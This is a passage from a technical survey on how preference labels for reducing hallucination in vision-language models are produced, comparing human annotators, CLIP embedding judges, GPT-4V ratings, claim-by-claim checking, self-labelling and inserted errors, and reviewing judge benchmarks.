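Reasonable people will also disagree about whether to label a claim a hallucination when the image neither confirms it nor rules it out. Mickus and colleagues told annotators to mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere, but to accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is visible. Calling a man a teacher also counted as a hallucination unless the picture made it very clear, for example by showing him in front of a class. Neuhaus and Hein found more ambiguous cases than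 wrong ones among POPE's official "yes" answers.

The flip rate has no clear meaning for an ambiguous pair because neither order is simply wrong. A written rule makes the labels more consistent, but it also biases them all in the same direction. For example, if annotators reject every guess about a location, the trained model will probably make fewer such guesses, even in some cases where users would have found them helpful.

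### What does a better label cost?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues give two average times for one long image question, over eight minutes in one passage and six minutes in another. At those speeds, their 9,575 long questions alone would take roughly 960 to 1,280 hours. Mickus and colleagues paid their annotators, mostly university students, about €15 an hour. At that rate, one of Zhang, Yu and colleagues' long questions would cost about €1.50 to €2.00.

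Ranking four responses without ties yields six pairs, which lowers the price to 25 to 33 euro cents per pair, close to the 30 US cents that Sun and colleagues paid per comparison. But the pairs are not independent, because each response appears in three of them, so one overlooked error can produce several wrong labels.

Having three people label each example instead of one triples the cost. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would cut an error rate of 18% to about 9%. The gain would be smaller where all three overlook the same detail, and annotators cannot determine by voting what an ambiguous image shows.

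## How does embedding similarity label responses, and where does it fail?

In *CLIP-DPO* (2024), Ouali, Bulat and colleagues built a training set of 750,000 labeled comparisons without human labels or paid services. Human labels would have cost $225,000 at the 30 cents per comparison that Sun and colleagues paid. They instead used an embedding model, which measures how closely a text matches an image but cannot write text or answer questions.

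### How an embedding model scores a caption

The best-known model of this kind is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and both produce vectors of the same length. Embedding similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image vector u and a text vector v:

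cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine between every image and every text in the batch. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ]

where s_ij is the cosine between image i and text j, and τ is a number that the model learns during training. The loss is small when an image's own text scores well above all the others. A second term does the same for each text against all the images.

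To label a preference pair, the judge computes the cosine between each response's vector and the image's vector, then labels the response with the higher cosine as preferred. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with (0.6, 0.8) for the kitchen photograph, (0.8, 0.6) for the table response and (1, 0) for the sink response. All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The table response scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the sink response scores 0.60, so the judge labels the table response as preferred.

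Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and even a good caption has a cosine of only about 0.3. Researchers often multiply cosines by 100, so a typical score is about 30. Radford and colleagues did not let τ fall below 0.01. At that value, a gap of only two points, such as 31 against 29, gives the higher-scoring caption a probability of 88%. This is the probability of picking an image's own text over another image's text, not the probability that a label is right when two captions of the same image differ in one detail.

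### From captions to 750,000 pairs

Ouali and colleagues started with 2.9 million images from the fine-tuning data of MobileVLM-v2, a family of small multimodal models. They had models from this family caption each image in response to five prompts. Mistral 7B, a text-only model, then used the captions to write two questions per image, each with a right and a wrong answer.

The judge was DFN ViT-H/14, a larger CLIP-type model trained on more carefully selected data. It scored every caption, and several filters followed:

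- Images of text had the highest scores, so the researchers kept only some of them.
- They removed captions with a score below about 28, and also long captions, because CLIP learned mostly from short texts.
- They formed pairs only from captions of similar length whose scores differed by more than about 2 points.
- From the remaining pairs for each image, they kept the one with the largest gap.

This produced about 700,000 caption pairs. Another 50,000 pairs came from the questions, where Mistral had already labeled which answer was right and CLIP only removed weak matches.

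In one of the resulting pairs, the preferred response is "A man in orange shirt kicking a soccer ball" and the rejected one is "A group of people kicking a soccer ball". In another, the preferred response is "An Apple computer with a laptop computer sitting on a desk" and the rejected one is "A laptop and a desktop computer are sitting on a desk". The second pair seems to reward naming the brand more than avoiding a false statement.

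### How often was the judge right?

Before building this set, Ouali and colleagues tested whether CLIP could catch errors that a multimodal model would miss. They took 1,000 detailed captions and had GPT-4 write three false versions of each, one with an added object, one with a changed attribute and one with a changed relation. They kept only the false captions to which LLaVA-1.5 7B assigned a higher probability than the true one, which left 61 with a false object, 76 with a false attribute and 119 with a false relation. CLIP scored the true caption higher in 83% of the cases with a false object and in at least 59% of those with a false attribute or relation.

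The samples are small, so the 83% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 91%, and 59% on 76 or 119 captions is hardly distinguishable from chance. The test also includes only cases that LLaVA got wrong. These are useful for showing that CLIP can add something, but a judge that labels a whole dataset also has to get the other cases right, and CLIP may misrank some that LLaVA would have ranked correctly.

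*SugarCrepe*, by Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), is a much larger test in a similar format. Each of its 7,512 cases has one image, a true caption and a false one. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) report that DFN H/14 chose the true caption in 84.0% of cases. Just over half of the cases concern objects, so this result is consistent with the 83% above. If the pairs in a training set were equally difficult, about 16% of the labels would be flipped.

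### What happened to the trained models?

Ouali and colleagues trained four models on their pairs and tested them on AMBER. The table gives each score before and after training.

| Model | Object-level hallucination (CHAIR, %) | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | Object coverage (%) | F1 on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 7.8 → 3.7 | 36.4 → 16.6 | 51.0 → 47.8 | 74.7 → 82.9 |
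| MobileVLM-v2 1.7B | 3.8 → 4.2 | 8.9 → 10.8 | 39.6 → 38.9 | 66.5 → 74.9 |
| MobileVLM-v2 3B | 4.8 → 4.7 | 11.1 → 13.1 | 38.7 → 41.5 | 76.7 → 80.3 |
| MobileVLM-v2 7B | 4.4 → 4.0 | 10.4 → 10.1 | 38.9 → 38.0 | 74.1 → 80.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 improved most. Its hallucination rates fell by more than half while its coverage fell by only 3.2 points, so less complete descriptions probably explain only a small part of the improvement. The MobileVLM models' descriptions contained fewer objects to begin with, and few of those were hallucinated, so there was little to correct. For the 1.7B model, the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose by 1.9 points, or about 19 descriptions, which could be due to chance.

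AMBER also has a combined score, the average of F1 and 100 minus CHAIR. The 1.7B model's combined score rose from 81.4 to 85.3, although its descriptions became slightly worse. The whole gain came from the yes/no questions, where accuracy also rose, from 65.4% to 71.2%.

### What embedding similarity misses

CLIP often fails to score the true caption highest when many of the alternatives contain invented objects. In *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) paired each image with one true caption and 27 false ones, most of which contained one to three inserted objects. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 scored the true caption highest in 19.0% of cases and a DFN model of the same size in 32.9%, compared with 3.6% expected by chance.

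These results do not mean that most preference labels would be wrong, because a label needs only one comparison. If the 27 comparisons were independent, a judge that got 94% of them right would get all 27 right 19% of the time. They are not independent, so CLIP's rate per comparison is probably lower than 94%. Some of the false captions also only leave out an object, which is not a hallucination.

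Liu and colleagues attribute the errors to CLIP's training. The other texts in a training batch describe other images, so CLIP can usually match an image to its text by general subject, and training does little to teach it details. When they fine-tuned a small CLIP model on captions with inserted and deleted objects, its score on their test rose from 14.3% to 82.5%. GPT models wrote the false captions for both training and testing, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognise GPT's style of editing.

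Word order and relations are even harder for embedding similarity to capture. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes earlier evidence that CLIP treats a caption as an unordered collection of concepts. "A red tin next to a blue bottle" and "a blue tin next to a red bottle" contain the same words, so a judge that works this way would score them almost the same.

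Delisle and Perona tested 22 embedding models on 1,776 pairs of synthetic images. The two images in each pair differ in a single detail, and their captions differ in the same detail. A model passes if both correct matches of image and caption score higher than both incorrect ones, which random scores would achieve 16.7% of the time. All 22 models did worse than that overall, including DFN H/14 at 10.8%. The models passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of cases where one object's colour changed, but 21 of the 22 passed at most 5.8% of cases where two objects swapped colours.

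Delisle and Perona conclude that the models systematically prefer the wrong arrangement, but the result may have a simpler explanation. A model that gives one caption the higher score regardless of the image will always fail this test, because that caption is wrong for one of the two images. With only one image to label, the same model would be right about half the time.

Such fixed preferences would still be a problem in training. On another test, Delisle and Perona found that CLIP B/32 chose the correct word in 92.2% of cases where it was "on", but in only 22.3% where it was "under". A multimodal model trained on CLIP B/32's labels could learn to write "on" more often, whatever the image shows.

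A high score on older word-order tests is poor evidence that a model uses the image. Hsieh and colleagues found that models that receive only text beat CLIP on nine of ten existing tasks, because many of the false captions were implausible ("The grass is eating the horse") or ungrammatical.

Counting is another weakness. *Can CLIP Count Stars?* (2024) concluded from hand-made test sets that CLIP models do not understand quantity well. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) tried to improve this by training CLIP on extra captions in which only the number was wrong. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) tested DFN ViT-H-14 on 15 pairs of images for each of nine visual patterns. The model matched 10 pairs correctly for colour, but only four for counting, four for position and two for text. In the kitchen example, an embedding judge therefore has a fair chance of catching the sink but little chance of catching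 the miscounted chairs.

The judge and the model in training may also share weaknesses. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP model as its vision encoder, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* found a correlation of more than 0.7 between LLaVA-1.5's scores and CLIP's on the nine patterns. The errors LLaVA makes most often are therefore likely to be among those CLIP detects worst.

The later parts of a long response, where hallucinated objects are more common, have the least influence on CLIP's score. The original text encoder accepts at most 76 tokens, and *Long-CLIP* (2024) found that text beyond the first 20 or so barely improved its matching. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) found that training on longer texts did not remove the bias towards early words and summary sentences.

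Newer embedding models handle long text better. *Clipstral* (2026) reports that, on a set of long image captions, its model ranked the correct match first in 92.7% of cases, compared with 70.0% to 83.1% for five rivals, some of which cut off much of the text. However, the task requires telling apart captions of different images, which is easier than noticing one false object in an otherwise accurate description.

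Text inside an image can affect its CLIP score more than everything else in the image. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that about half of the images in LAION-2B, a large public collection of image-text pairs, contain text, and that about 30% of the words in the captions appear in that text. CLIP models learn to match this text to the captions. *TikZero* (2025) found that for figure-generating models that tended to copy caption words into their figures, hiding those words cut the CLIP score to between 34% and 51% of its original value. Similarly, a response that quotes a shop sign in the image could score higher than a more accurate response that doesn't.

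### What filtering repairs, and what it costs

*CLIP-DPO* uses filters to address several of these weaknesses. Removing long captions avoids text that CLIP would largely ignore, and matching caption lengths prevents a preference for longer or shorter captions. Keeping fewer images of text reduces the influence of visible writing.

Requiring a minimum gap between scores reduces label errors because a judge that makes random errors is more often right when the scores are far apart. Suppose the better caption's lead is normally distributed, with a mean of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2 points. Then 31% of the labels will be wrong. Keeping only pairs whose scores differ by more than 2 points leaves 38% of the pairs, and 18% of their labels are wrong. Captions are easy to generate, so the discarded pairs are easy to replace.

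This calculation does not apply to systematic errors. If a caption scores 5 points higher because it repeats the words on a sign, the filter will keep the pair, and choosing the largest gap for each image makes that more likely. The minimum score of 28 does not solve the problem either. In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023), CLIP's scores for matching images and for similar but wrong ones overlapped heavily, so no single cut-off could separate them.

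Filtering also did not make up for a weak judge. When Ouali and colleagues replaced DFN ViT-H/14 with the original CLIP ViT-L/14, the 1.7B model's combined AMBER score was 79.8 after training, lower than the 81.4 it had without training. With three stronger judges, the score was between 84.3 and 85.3. This suggests that the filters did not produce most of the improvement, although CLIP models score on somewhat different scales, so cut-offs chosen for one may suit another badly.

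Filtering removes some kinds of error from the training set. A wrong count or a swapped colour barely changes the score, so pairs that differ only in this way rarely reach the minimum gap. Removing long captions also removes the errors that occur late in them. The remaining pairs are mostly short captions that differ in their main objects or in how specifically they name them.

Training on pairs with large gaps in CLIP score may also reduce object hallucination less. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), whose *DA-DPO* method uses CLIP scores to weight training pairs, split an existing preference set into quarters by how far CLIP scored the preferred response above the rejected one. They then trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on each quarter separately. Before training, 54.7% of the model's Object HalBench responses contained a hallucination. Training on the quarter with the largest gaps reduced this to 52.7%,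 while training on the quarter with the smallest gaps reduced it to 41.3%.

In that set, responses were labelled as rejected because they came from weakened images or had errors added, not because of their CLIP scores, so the quarter with the smallest gaps probably includes pairs that CLIP would have labelled the wrong way round. On AMBER, the four quarters gave nearly the same hallucination rates, but coverage was 55.0% with the largest gaps and 62.0% with the smallest. A large gap may therefore make a label more reliable but the pair less useful for training.

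Liang and colleagues have since compared CLIP labels with GPT-4V labels on the same candidate responses, which separates the effect of the judge from that of the captions. AMBER's scores for descriptions cannot show whether the models that Ouali and colleagues trained still get the number or position of objects wrong.

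## How does a multimodal model label responses?

A multimodal model can follow instructions, unlike an embedding model, so researchers can ask it whether there are two chairs in the kitchen or have it write a faulty version of a correct answer.

### Rating whole responses

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, had GPT-4V rate complete responses. The dataset, which first appeared in *Silkie* (2023), contains 82,385 instructions about 67,000 images. They range from requests for a description to questions about medical scans and attempts to provoke harmful answers. For each instruction, the researchers collected responses from at least four models, drawn at random from a pool of 12 that included GPT-4V itself. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four responses in one query, and gave each response three scores from 1 to 5, with reasons:

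- Helpfulness is how well the response answers the request and adds to the user's understanding of the image.
- Visual faithfulness is how well it matches the image. A 1 means "significantly inaccurate", and a 3 allows for subtle inaccuracies.
- Ethical considerations cover safety, privacy, fairness and harm.

The researchers averaged each response's three scores, paired the responses to each instruction, and marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Discarding ties left 399,400 pairs. GPT-4V cost about $0.004 per instruction, or $330 for the whole set. At the price Sun and colleagues paid crowdworkers, the same number of pairs would have cost about $120,000.

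Because the scores are averaged, the preferred response may contain more hallucinations. Suppose two responses both score 5 for ethics. One scores 5 for helpfulness and 3 for faithfulness, and the other scores 3 and 4. The first is preferred because its average is 4.33 and the other's is 4.00, although it is less faithful to the image. The tie-break rule that Sun and colleagues gave their crowdworkers avoids this.

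GPT-4V also seems to have had trouble separating helpfulness from faithfulness. Its scores for the two had similar distributions, and Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that helpfulness influenced the faithfulness scores. In one case, the question was whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. One response said yes and the other said no, yet GPT-4V gave both 5 for helpfulness. For faithfulness, it gave the "no" response 5 and the "yes" response 1, which decided the label. All the human annotators could see the clock, so GPT-4V had labeled the wrong response as better.

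The labels also partly reflect which model wrote each response. GPT-4V's own responses averaged 4.70, while those of the next best model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged 3.95. GPT-4V was probably the better model, but Li, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have favoured its own detailed style.

One experiment tested whether a simple rule could replace GPT-4V's ratings. Training the open model Qwen-VL-Chat on the ratings raised its perception score on MME, a general test of multimodal models, from 1,439 to 1,540. Training it to always prefer GPT-4V's response lowered the score to 1,210, partly because the trained model gave long answers where the test required a fixed format. Training it to always prefer the longest response lowered the score to 1,334. The ratings therefore contained useful information beyond which model wrote a response and how long it was.

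Rating a whole response is harder for weaker judges because they must find every error and combine them into one score. For comparison with their method, Yu, Zhang and colleagues prompted models to give a response one point if it mentions no absent objects, another if all attributes and positions are right, and a third if all relations are right. On this scale, a response with one invented object loses the same point as a response with five. Open models gave unreliable labels with this prompt.

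### Checking one claim at a time

The method that Yu, Zhang and colleagues developed instead, RLAIF-V, gives the judge a series of small questions:

1. The model in training writes several responses to the same image and prompt. Only the random seed changes.
2. A small text-only model, Llama 3 8B, splits each response into claims. It rewrites each fact as a sentence that makes sense by itself and leaves out opinions.
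3. The text-only model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question.
4. The judge, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, receives the image and one question at a time. A program reads off the probability that it will answer "yes" (p_yes) and the probability that it will answer "no" (p_no). If p_no is larger, the claim counts as rejected.
5. The score of a response is minus the number of rejected claims. Any two responses with different scores can form a pair, with the higher score preferred. The researchers keep at most two pairs per prompt, chosen at random.
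6. They discard pairs in which the preferred response is too short, so that the average lengths nearly match.

They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on the resulting pairs with DPO, then repeated the process with the updated model, for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. Collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, eight times as long as the training.

Suppose the kitchen photograph also shows two chairs at the table and a small red kettle on the stove. Response A describes the stove, the table and the kettle correctly. Response B describes the stove, the table and the chairs correctly but adds a sink that isn't in the photograph. The table below gives invented probabilities for a judge that overlooks the kettle.

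| Response | Claim | True? | p_yes | p_no | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | There is a stove. | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| A | A wooden table stands beside the stove. | Yes | 0.90 | 0.08 | Accepted |
| A | There is a kettle on the stove. | Yes | 0.41 | 0.56 | Rejected |
| A | The kettle is red. | Yes | 0.44 | 0.52 | Rejected |
| B | There is a stove. | Yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
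| B | There is a sink beside the stove. | No | 0.22 | 0.75 | Rejected |
| B | There is a wooden table. | Yes | 0.95 | 0.04 | Accepted |
| B | There are two chairs. | Yes | 0.81 | 0.17 | Accepted |
| B | The chairs are at the table. | Yes | 0.85 | 0.12 | Accepted |

If the judge had detected the kettle, A would have scored 0 and B −1, so A would have been preferred. Because the judge missed it, A scores −2 and B still scores −1, which reverses the label. If the judge had misjudged only one of the two kettle claims, the responses would have tied at −1 and formed no pair. One misjudged claim therefore cannot reverse a pair, but a single mistake about an object can, because a response often makes several claims about the same object.

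Independent errors are less harmful. If the judge got each of these nine claims wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, A and B would tie in 24% of cases and the label would be reversed in 6%, or about 7% of the labels left after discarding ties. These figures assume that the responses truly differ by one false claim, and larger differences would be reversed less often.

The verdicts don't reflect how confident the judge is, so the kettle claims, which the judge narrowly rejected, count as much against A as the sink counts against B. The wording of the questions can also cause errors. The instructions for step 3 require any "not" or "no" in a claim to stay in the question, so "There is no sink" becomes something like "Is there no sink?" A judge that answers "no" may mean that there is no sink, but the program would count the claim as rejected.

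Yu, Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring responses by the percentage of claims rejected. Suppose one response has one false claim out of four (25%) and another has two out of ten (20%). The second has the better percentage even though it has more false claims. Adding safe, obvious claims to a response therefore improves its score without removing any errors. The model hallucinated in 27.1% of its Object HalBench responses after training on labels from percentages, compared with 13.3% after training on labels from counts.

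### Why both responses come from the same model

If most preferred responses came from GPT-4V and most rejected ones from LLaVA, DPO could teach the trained model GPT-4V's phrasing instead of accuracy.

When one model generates both responses under the same settings, each of its habits is equally likely to appear in either response. Individual pairs still differ in style, but these differences average out over many pairs, except where they affect the judge's score.

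A longer response usually makes more claims, so the judge has more chances to reject one. The length filter is needed because counting rejected claims favours short responses. Two responses of equal length can still differ in how many claims they make. Step 2 leaves out opinions, so a sentence such as "The room looks inviting" adds length but no claim for the judge to reject.

This doesn't seem to have made the trained model less informative. *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (Han, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA 1.5 7B mentioned 51.4% of AMBER's annotated objects both before and after this training, while the share of its descriptions containing a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 16.4%.

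### When a model checks its own responses

In a second experiment, Yu, Zhang and colleagues used OmniLMM, a model with 12 billion parameters, both to write the responses and to judge the claims. After training, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. Human readers found hallucinations in 35.6% of its MHumanEval responses, down from 52.7%.

A model can correct errors it has just made because checking a claim is often easier than writing a description. When the model is asked separately, "Is there a sink?", the earlier words that made "sink" likely are gone, it has only one object to look for, and it can answer in one word. In an example from Han and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 described a dining table and a potted plant in a living room that had neither. Asked about each object separately, it answered "no" both times.

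In a manual check of 100 such answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, 94% of the "no" answers and 97% of the "yes" answers about objects were right. The figures were 80% and 82% for attributes, and 77% and 74% for relations. If the sample was split evenly over these six groups, each figure rests on only about 17 answers. Still, the results suggest that the model judges whether an object is present much more accurately than how objects relate to each other.

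Han and colleagues then had the model write three descriptions of each of 50,000 images and asked it only about the objects it had mentioned, since this worked better than including attributes and relations. In each pair, they preferred the description with fewer "no" answers, and they discarded ties. This left 26,720 pairs, so at least 23,000 images produced no pairs. They added 19,844 pairs of answers to questions, which they did check for attributes and relations. The method relied on GPT-4 to extract the claims for these, but not to judge whether the claims were true.

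A self-labelling model can only penalise errors that it contradicts when questioned. If LLaVA-1.5 describes a sink that is not in the image and then answers "yes" when asked whether there is one, the description receives no penalty for the error. Some models may rarely contradict themselves; InstructBLIP never did in the POPE experiments.

After training, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4% to 10.3%, while coverage fell only from 51.4% to 50.2%. But its accuracy on yes/no questions about relations dropped from 73.9% to 64.5% because it answered "no" too often. It correctly answered 86.8% of the questions whose answer was "no", up from 60.2%, but only 54.5% of its "no" answers were right, down from 72.0%.

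The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained much less from its own labels. Its hallucination rate fell from 26.6% to 25.2% on AMBER descriptions and from 15.1% to 11.5% on Object HalBench.

### Pairs made by inserting errors

Pairs made by inserting errors into an answer need no judge. For their dataset, POVID, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4V to make each answer wrong while keeping its general meaning. For descriptions, they suggested adding objects that often appear in similar scenes, or changing numbers, relations or attributes. For questions that require reasoning, GPT-4V also changed the reasoning. In one example, a person stands beside a lake at sunset, but the corrupted answer describes the lake as a field of ice and concludes that the person is not standing next to water.

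The label for such a pair can be right even if the original answer contains mistakes, because the corrupted version usually contains the same mistakes and more. The label is wrong only if GPT-4V's changes accidentally make the answer more accurate, for instance by adding an object that is in the image.

To get errors closer to the model's own, Zhou and colleagues also added noise to the images during training. The model saw the noisy image and the beginning of the preferred answer, and its most probable next word became part of a second rejected answer. After "there are a knife and", a moderately noisy image made "fork" more likely than the correct word, "plate". (With more noise, the most likely word was "pixel".)

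Before training, 66.8% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions contained a hallucinated object. Training on GPT-4V's inserted errors reduced this to 39.6%, training on the noisy images alone reduced it to 50.4%, and training on both reduced it to 31.8%. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) later tested the published model and found much smaller reductions, from 51.4% to 45.8% on MSCOCO images and from 32.5% to 31.5% on AMBER. Different prompts or length limits may explain part of the gap, but POVID's benefit evidently depends on how one measures it.

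In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model they were training corrupt its own descriptions. They counted which objects it tended to mention together, then replaced about a fifth of the sentences in each description, favouring later ones, where hallucinations are more common. For each replacement, they chose an object that often accompanies those already mentioned, started a sentence such as "There is a sink", and had the model continue it without seeing the image.

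In their tests, the realism of the errors used in training affected how often LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated objects. The table gives the share of its descriptions that contained a hallucinated object after training on each kind of error.

| Error in the rejected response | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 51.0 |
| New sentence about an object that often accompanies the others | 38.1 |
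| New sentence about a random object | 44.4 |
| One object word swapped for another | 49.6 |
| New sentence with no object suggested | 66.7 |

Swapping one word often produced an absurd sentence. The model could probably identify such a response as the worse one using the text alone, so it learned little about describing images. When the researchers did not suggest an object, the model's new sentence was not reliably false, and training on these pairs made hallucination worse.

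The best version has a similar weakness. The program checks that the description doesn't mention the object it adds, but not that the object is absent from the image. A kitchen description may leave out a sink that is in the image, and the program would then add the sink as an "error". Objects that often occur together make the most realistic errors, but they are also the most likely to be in the image.

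*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that inserted errors teach a model to compare texts rather than use the image, so it changes the image instead of the text. The preferred response comes from the original image plus an enlarged crop of the region the model attended to most, and the rejected response comes from a copy with that region partly erased. A second kind of pair contrasts a clean image with a noisy one.

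The same model writes both responses, and nobody checks which is more accurate. The filters test only whether the text is fluent and whether the two responses have suitably different probabilities. A model can guess correctly from a damaged image or make a mistake with a clear one. In the pairs with a crop, the preferred response also comes from a specially written prompt, while the rejected one comes from the original prompt. Using different prompts could bring back the style differences that sampling under identical settings removes.

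### Several judges and a self-written correction

Lim and colleagues combined newer judges with corrections made by the model being trained. A program first breaks a description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors, YOLO and Grounding DINO, look for each object. If they disagree, two versions of the multimodal model Qwen3-VL check for the object. The Qwen3-VL models also check the attributes and relations of every object confirmed as present. A claim counts as ambiguous whenever two judges give different answers.

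If two judges each mislabeled 10% of claims, and their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of claims and be wrong on 1.2% of those. The real improvement is probably smaller, especially for claims about attributes and relations, because two models from the same family are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

The model being trained receives the list of errors and rewrites its description. It first removes or replaces the false parts, then adds missing details. The judges check the new version, and the model tries again if they find more hallucinations. With the 7B model, a description is discarded if it still fails after three attempts. The final version becomes the preferred response, and the original becomes the rejected one.

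Lim and colleagues had the model write the corrections itself because a stronger model's text can be too unlike its own. They took 200 faulty descriptions written by LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared GPT-4V's corrections with LLaVA's. LLaVA assigned much lower probability to GPT-4V's corrections than to the original descriptions, but about the same probability to its own corrections as to the originals.

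After LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on 5,200 such pairs, 12.6% of its AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, down from 32.5%. However, coverage also fell, from 50.5% to 40.8%, despite the step that adds missing details, so some of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects. For the 13B model, coverage fell by a similar amount and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 54% to 58%.

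## What mistakes do multimodal judges make?

Researchers test a judge on preference pairs labelled by people and count how often it picks the response people preferred. Random guessing would score 50%. The score depends on the pairs as much as on the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, has scored from 51% to more than 95%.

### How often do judges pick the better response?

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) includes the test closest to hallucination labelling, with 749 of its 1,250 pairs about hallucination. The table gives the share of those 749 pairs that each judge got right. The figures for the two trained reward models and for Qwen2.5-VL come from *Learning What Matters* (2026), which introduced VL-MDR.

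| Judge | Type | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-VL-Reward 7B | Trained reward model | 79.8 |
| VL-MDR 7B | Trained reward model | 75.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | General model | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o | General model | 67.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | General model | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | General model | 32.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | General model | 19.1 |

These pairs were chosen to be hard. The hallucination pairs came from the corrected, claim-checked and deliberately corrupted datasets described earlier. Four small multimodal models judged each pair three times, and Li, Wei and colleagues kept only the pairs for which each model's majority verdict contradicted the published label. People then checked the remaining 3,785 pairs, which included some on general topics, and kept 932. They removed pairs with a wrong label, pairs in which both responses were wrong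 and pairs that differed only in style, among others. So even when all four judges contradicted a published label, it often wasn't clear that the judges were wrong.

The selection also explains the scores below 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four models used as filters, so its score had to be low. Qwen2-VL-72B was not a filter, but it evidently shares many errors with the 7B model.

For the same reason, the scores overstate how often a judge errs on ordinary pairs. Suppose the small models all fail on 60 of 1,000 ordinary pairs, and a better judge gets 72% of those 60 right and 98% of the other 940. Its error rate is 28% on the 60 but under 4% on all 1,000. When Li, Wei and colleagues drew pairs at random with the same mix of tasks, the Gemini models got more than 95% right.

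That figure may overstate how well judges do on pairs made to train a model on its own responses. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) collected long answers for *Multimodal RewardBench* without selecting for pairs that judges fail on, but the answers came mostly from strong models, whose errors can be subtle. The 623 pairs of image descriptions and other long answers each had one correct answer and one with a major error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each chose the correct one 62.6% of the time, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 63.5% of the time.

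Errors in the human labels explain little of the judges' 37% error rate. Three annotators judged whether each response was correct, and all three agreed in 75% of cases. If they erred independently, each annotator was wrong about 9% of the time and the majority vote about 2% of the time. Perhaps 5% of the pairs would then contain no real difference, which is far too few to explain the judges' errors.

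*Multimodal RewardBench 2*, by Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025), tests newer judges. In three of its four tasks, judges compare generated images or mixtures of images and text, so the results provide little evidence about hallucination in descriptions. In the fourth, they compare answers to problems that require reasoning about an image. Gemini 3 Pro chose the better answer 79.5% of the time, GPT-5 70.2%, the open model Qwen3-VL-32B 56.6% and GPT-4o 51.9%. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating the strongest models. Many of the preference labels and test scores in this field come from GPT-4o or its predecessor, GPT-4V, though the responses they judged usually came from weaker models.

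Hu and colleagues put human performance above 90%. On the three generation tasks, annotators agreed with one another in 95.6% of cases, but only after the researchers dropped about half of the pairs, including those on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference. Before that, they removed pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine machine judges matched. Dropping disputed pairs raises the human figure, while the earlier filter lowers the machines' scores by removing pairs that are easy for them. The gap between humans and machines is probably smaller on unselected pairs.

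Specialised training has raised scores further, though the test data are not always independent of the training data. Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Rationale Matters*, trained a 7B judge that scored 75.2% on VL-RewardBench overall, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. The judge's training data included RLAIF-V and RLHF-V, which also supplied many of the benchmark's hallucination pairs, so some of the gain may come from training on pairs made in the same way.

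### Errors of perception

Judges sometimes misread the image, for example by missing a kettle on the stove or counting three chairs where there are two. Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that this is the main weakness of multimodal judges. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present. On pairs that required mathematical or expert reasoning, the average error rate across judges was 41.8%.

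However, the comparison is uneven because the pairs about objects, unlike the reasoning pairs, were filtered to keep only those that small models got wrong. In Multimodal RewardBench, which has no such filter, the order is reversed. Its three best judges got 86% to 87% right on short questions about images, but only 68% to 69% on mathematics and 56% to 65% on code.

Yasunaga and colleagues' results suggest that answer length is a bigger obstacle. The same three judges scored about 87% on short answers and about 63% on long ones. This fits the earlier finding that open models rated whole responses unreliably, and it supports labelling each claim separately.

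Larger models make fewer perception errors. Qwen2-VL's error rate on VL-RewardBench's counting pairs fell from 74.1% for the 7B version to 55.9% for the 72B version. The benchmark's selection of hard pairs inflates both figures, but both models judged the same pairs.

### Judging without the image

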